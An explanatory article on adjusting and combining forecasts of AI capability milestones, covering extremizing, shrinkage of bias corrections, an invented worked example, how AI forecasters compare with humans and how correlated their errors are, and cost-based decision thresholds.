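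Most of the evidence for extremizing comes from subjects other than AI. Le cites research by Baron and colleagues showing that extremizing improved calibration. On AI questions, a formula that Metaculus once used to make forecasts more confident helped with yes-or-no questions but not with numeric ones.

Extremizing makes overconfident forecasts worse. Le found slopes from 0.69 to 0.97 in Kalshi's weather contracts during the last two days, so correcting those forecasts meant multiplying their log-odds by less than 1. Qiu and Qiu found overpriced favorites in Polymarket's weather contracts, and those prices would need the same correction.

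An adjustment fitted to past forecasts can also fail on new ones. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on an AI forecaster's answers to questions released between May and July 2026. Platt scaling, which fits the same intercept and slope as Le's formula, worsened the Brier score by 1.7%. Averaging ten runs of the forecaster improved the score by 6.6%.

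### Shrinking a correction

When a correction rests on a few outcomes, much of it may be luck. It is therefore better to apply only part of it:

applied correction = estimated correction × τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the estimate, and τ is how large such biases typically are. Both are in log-odds.

Applying this to AI capabilities requires estimating the correction from past forecasts and their outcomes. If a crowd gave a 25% chance to a score at least as high as the actual one, tripling those odds would have made that score its median forecast, which is a correction of 1.10 in log-odds. The LEAP experts' FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 implies a correction of about that size. The XPT experts' forecasts on three benchmarks imply 0.89 on average, and the AI Digest respondents' FrontierMath forecast implies almost none. The three figures average 0.66, so doubling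 the odds (0.69) is a fair summary.

The standard error is much larger than the agreement between the first two figures suggests. Even for an unbiased crowd, estimates from single results have a standard deviation of 1.8. If the record since 2021 contains about three separate surprises, the standard error s is 1.8/√3, or about 1.05. With τ = 1 (biases of up to a factor of 2.7 in the odds are common), 48% of the correction remains, so the odds should be multiplied by 1.4 instead of 2. With τ = 0.5, the factor is only 1.1. If thirty unrelated results gave the same estimate and τ were 1, the factor would be 1.9.

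Le's results support this caution. In Kalshi's political markets, the slope was 0.53 higher for trades of more than 100 contracts than for single-contract trades, and the interval around that gap was well above zero. On Polymarket, the gap was only 0.11 and could have been due to chance. Applying the full Kalshi figure to Polymarket would have overcorrected the forecasts.

Yuan and colleagues also tested James–Stein shrinkage, which pulls a set of estimates toward their average, and found that it improved the Brier score by 0.9%. This is weak support for shrinking corrections, because they applied the method to forecasts.

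Shrinking the correction makes the forecast less accurate when the bias is as large as it first appears. If a panel forecasts 10% and its odds should be tripled, the true probability is 25%, but a shrunken correction that multiplies the odds by 1.4 gives only 13%.

### An invented example: 6 cents, 15% and 25%

Suppose that in December 2026 a reader wants the probability that an AI system will reach a certain score on a difficult benchmark by the end of 2027. A market prices the milestone at 6 cents, a forecasting platform gives 15% and an expert panel gives 25% (all invented figures). The three forecasts are comparable because they have the same deadline and settlement rules.

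The reader could choose corrections that mostly lower the forecasts. Losses on Polymarket's cheap Tech contracts suggest cutting the market price by about a fifth, and Yang's formula for Metaculus lowers that platform's figure to 9.3%. The panel's figure stays unchanged.

The reader could instead give more weight to the capability record and multiply the odds from the platform and the panel by 1.4. The market price would stay at 6%, assuming the two biases roughly cancel.

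| Source | Published | Mostly lowered | Mostly raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 6% | 4.8% | 6% |
| Platform | 15% | 9.3% | 19.8% |
| Expert panel | 25% | 25% | 31.8% |
| Log-odds average | 13.5% | 10.7% | 16.3% |

Both sets are defensible, so the reader should report a range of 11% to 16%.

That range comes from giving each source a third of the weight. If the market is busy and the reader gives it half the weight, the lowered set yields 9%. If hardly anyone trades the contract and the reader ignores it, the raised set yields 25%. The weight given to the market therefore affects the result more than the choice of corrections does. Before refining the corrections, it helps to find out how much money is behind the 6-cent price and what the experts know that the traders may not.

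Extremizing would not help here. A factor of 1.5 would turn the uncorrected 13.5% into 6% if everyone had started from 50%, but into 21% if everyone had started from 5%. The three groups have probably read much of the same news, so the right factor is likely close to 1.

### AI forecasters join the crowd

Readers can now also get forecasts from AI systems. Most combine a general model, such as Claude or GPT, with a program that makes it search for evidence and reason in steps. In 2026 the best did about as well as top human forecasters on ordinary questions.

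An AI finished third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 an AI called laertes was leading the summer edition with 661 points, that the best human had 621, and that AIs held five of the top ten places. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AIs finished first and second in September, the first win for an AI. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. When many AIs enter, one of them may win partly by luck.

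In FutureEval, a stricter test, Metaculus chooses the ten best bots on one set of questions, then compares them with ten professionals on another. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026 (95% interval from 4.9 behind to 2.4 ahead). In summer the gap was 0.26 points, which chance could easily explain. People still have an advantage as individuals. Four of the ten professionals outscored every bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

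*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports ForecastBench scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who always answered 50% would score 50. A forecaster would match the superforecasters' score, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.10, by giving 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't. The superforecasters' answers date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that the Forecasting Research Institute says grows less reliable over time.

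Questions about AI may be an exception. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Some experts disagree that there is a problem with these forecasts. The same few related surprises, described above, may simply have caught both humans and AI.

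The most striking miss is the 0.05% chance that Claude gave to a Riemann proof within 40 days. According to Mowshowitz, Claude called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". If the chance is the same each year, the Metaculus median of 2035 implies about 0.8% for a 40-day window, roughly 17 times Claude's estimate. People sometimes ask an oddly specific question because they have heard a rumor, and Claude later identified its biggest mistake as failing to treat the question itself as evidence that a proof might already exist.

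This single forecast can't show how often AI forecasters are this wrong, especially since people shared it because it looked foolish. But it does show that one extreme forecast can dominate an average of log-odds. Averaging the log-odds of Claude's 0.05% and a human forecast of 10% gives 0.7%, while the ordinary average is 5%. A reader should ask for the evidence behind such an extreme number before giving it that much influence.

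### Do AI forecasters share human biases?

AI forecasters are trained on human writing, so they may well have picked up human biases too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 settled Metaculus questions. All three leaned toward Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their errors also varied by subject much as human forecasters' errors did before ChatGPT came out (a correlation of 0.87). But that correlation rests on only five subjects, and the match disappeared in a smaller set of later questions.

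The models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) often avoided extreme probabilities, even when market prices were extreme. If newer models do the same, they will overestimate the chances of longshots, as traders do. Claude's 0.05% is a clear exception, and de Neufville notes that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident. They may also underestimate what AI can do if they don't search for the latest results, because a model's training data end months before anyone uses the model.

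An AI forecaster's answers to related questions can also contradict each other. Yuan and colleagues note that a forecaster may give a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%, even though every win by 5% is also a win by at least 1%. Anyone using an AI forecaster should therefore also ask for the probability that a milestone will not be reached, and for the probabilities of easier and harder versions of it. In their test, changing the answers just enough to make them consistent improved the Brier score by 2.8%. A small model trained to reconcile the answers using the reasoning behind them improved it by 9.3%.

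### How independent are their errors?

An AI forecaster adds most to a crowd when it makes different mistakes from the other members. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that the errors of three AI models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research, and concluded that asking all three is only slightly more informative than asking one.

That comparison probably exaggerates how similar the models are. The study measures error as the probability minus the outcome, so a surprising outcome gives all forecasters a large error in the same direction. For example, two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors. The human figure comes from a different study, and people answering the same 568 questions could also have had highly correlated errors.

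More recent models also tend to agree with one another, however. Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic combined forecasts from five models on 113 questions from 2025. The best combination of five forecasts used four of the models. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 100, replacing Grok 4 lowered the combination's score by 1.7 points, even though Grok 4 was only third best on its own. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points because each was a good substitute for the other. The researchers chose the best combination using the same questions on which they scored it, which overstates the gains, but the result fits the identity for averages.

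Using different models may help, and so may giving them different evidence. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model. Giving each model its own share of the evidence also reduced herding. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the median forecast of 12 models did not differ significantly in accuracy from the forecast of a crowd of 925 people. But the experiment used only 31 questions, too few to show that the two were equally accurate.

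AI forecasts can also partly repeat market prices. Good Judgment, whose superforecasters compete with AI forecasters, objects that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, most models generally stayed close to the market data they were given. Combining AI forecasts with market prices can still improve accuracy. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) was less accurate than market prices, but the combination was more accurate than the prices alone.

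In the invented example, suppose an AI forecaster that has seen the market's 6-cent price gives a 4% forecast. Counting it as a fourth independent source lowers the uncorrected average from 13.5% to 10%. Averaging it with the market first and counting the pair as one source gives 12.6%. The second method is better when the AI's forecast comes mostly from the price. The forecast deserves its own weight if the AI worked without seeing the price or found evidence that the traders seem to have missed.

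### When one kind of error costs more

A forecast of 11% to 16% does not say whether to prepare for the milestone. That depends on what preparing costs and how much it saves. If preparation costs C and avoids a loss of S should the milestone arrive, it is worth doing when

p × S > C, or p > C/S

Suppose a company can spend $2 million now to avoid a $20 million loss. It should prepare if the probability of the loss is above 10%, so it should prepare anywhere in the range from 11% to 16%. If preparing would avoid a loss of only $8 million, the threshold is 25% and the company should not prepare.

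The wider range of 9% to 25% includes the 10% threshold, but a company that can't narrow the range further should still prepare. Preparing wastes $0.2 million on average if the true probability is 9%, while failing to prepare costs $3 million on average if it is 25%.

False alarms can also cost more than misses. Suppose a research group could cancel a project because AI may soon make it unnecessary. Canceling would save $1 million if the milestone arrives but waste $9 million of work if it doesn't. The group should cancel only if the probability of the milestone is above 90%, so it can make the opposite choice from the company using the same forecast.

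The saving, S, is also a forecast. De Neufville points out that decision-makers need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it, as well as its probability. AI forecasters can answer many such questions cheaply, but estimating S requires answering a conditional question, "if we prepare, how much will we lose?" Alexander reports that about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

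When a forecast is for a quantity, the relative costs of planning for too much and too little determine which percentile to plan for. Suppose a data center operator's median forecast of next year's demand is 100 megawatts, and each megawatt of shortage costs four times as much as a megawatt of unused capacity. Adding one more megawatt is worthwhile as long as the chance of needing it is above 20%. The operator should therefore build for the 80th percentile, which might be 140 megawatts, while leaving the median forecast at 100.

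Analysts should report the probability they believe and apply caution only when deciding how to act on it. If an analyst believes 14% but reports 30% to be safe, a company that could avoid an $8 million loss by spending $2 million will spend it, even though the expected saving is only $1.1 million. Someone else may use the same report to pay 30 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens and is worth only 14 cents. The analyst's past forecasts also can't be used to measure bias, because nobody can tell how much of each error was misjudgment and how much was caution.
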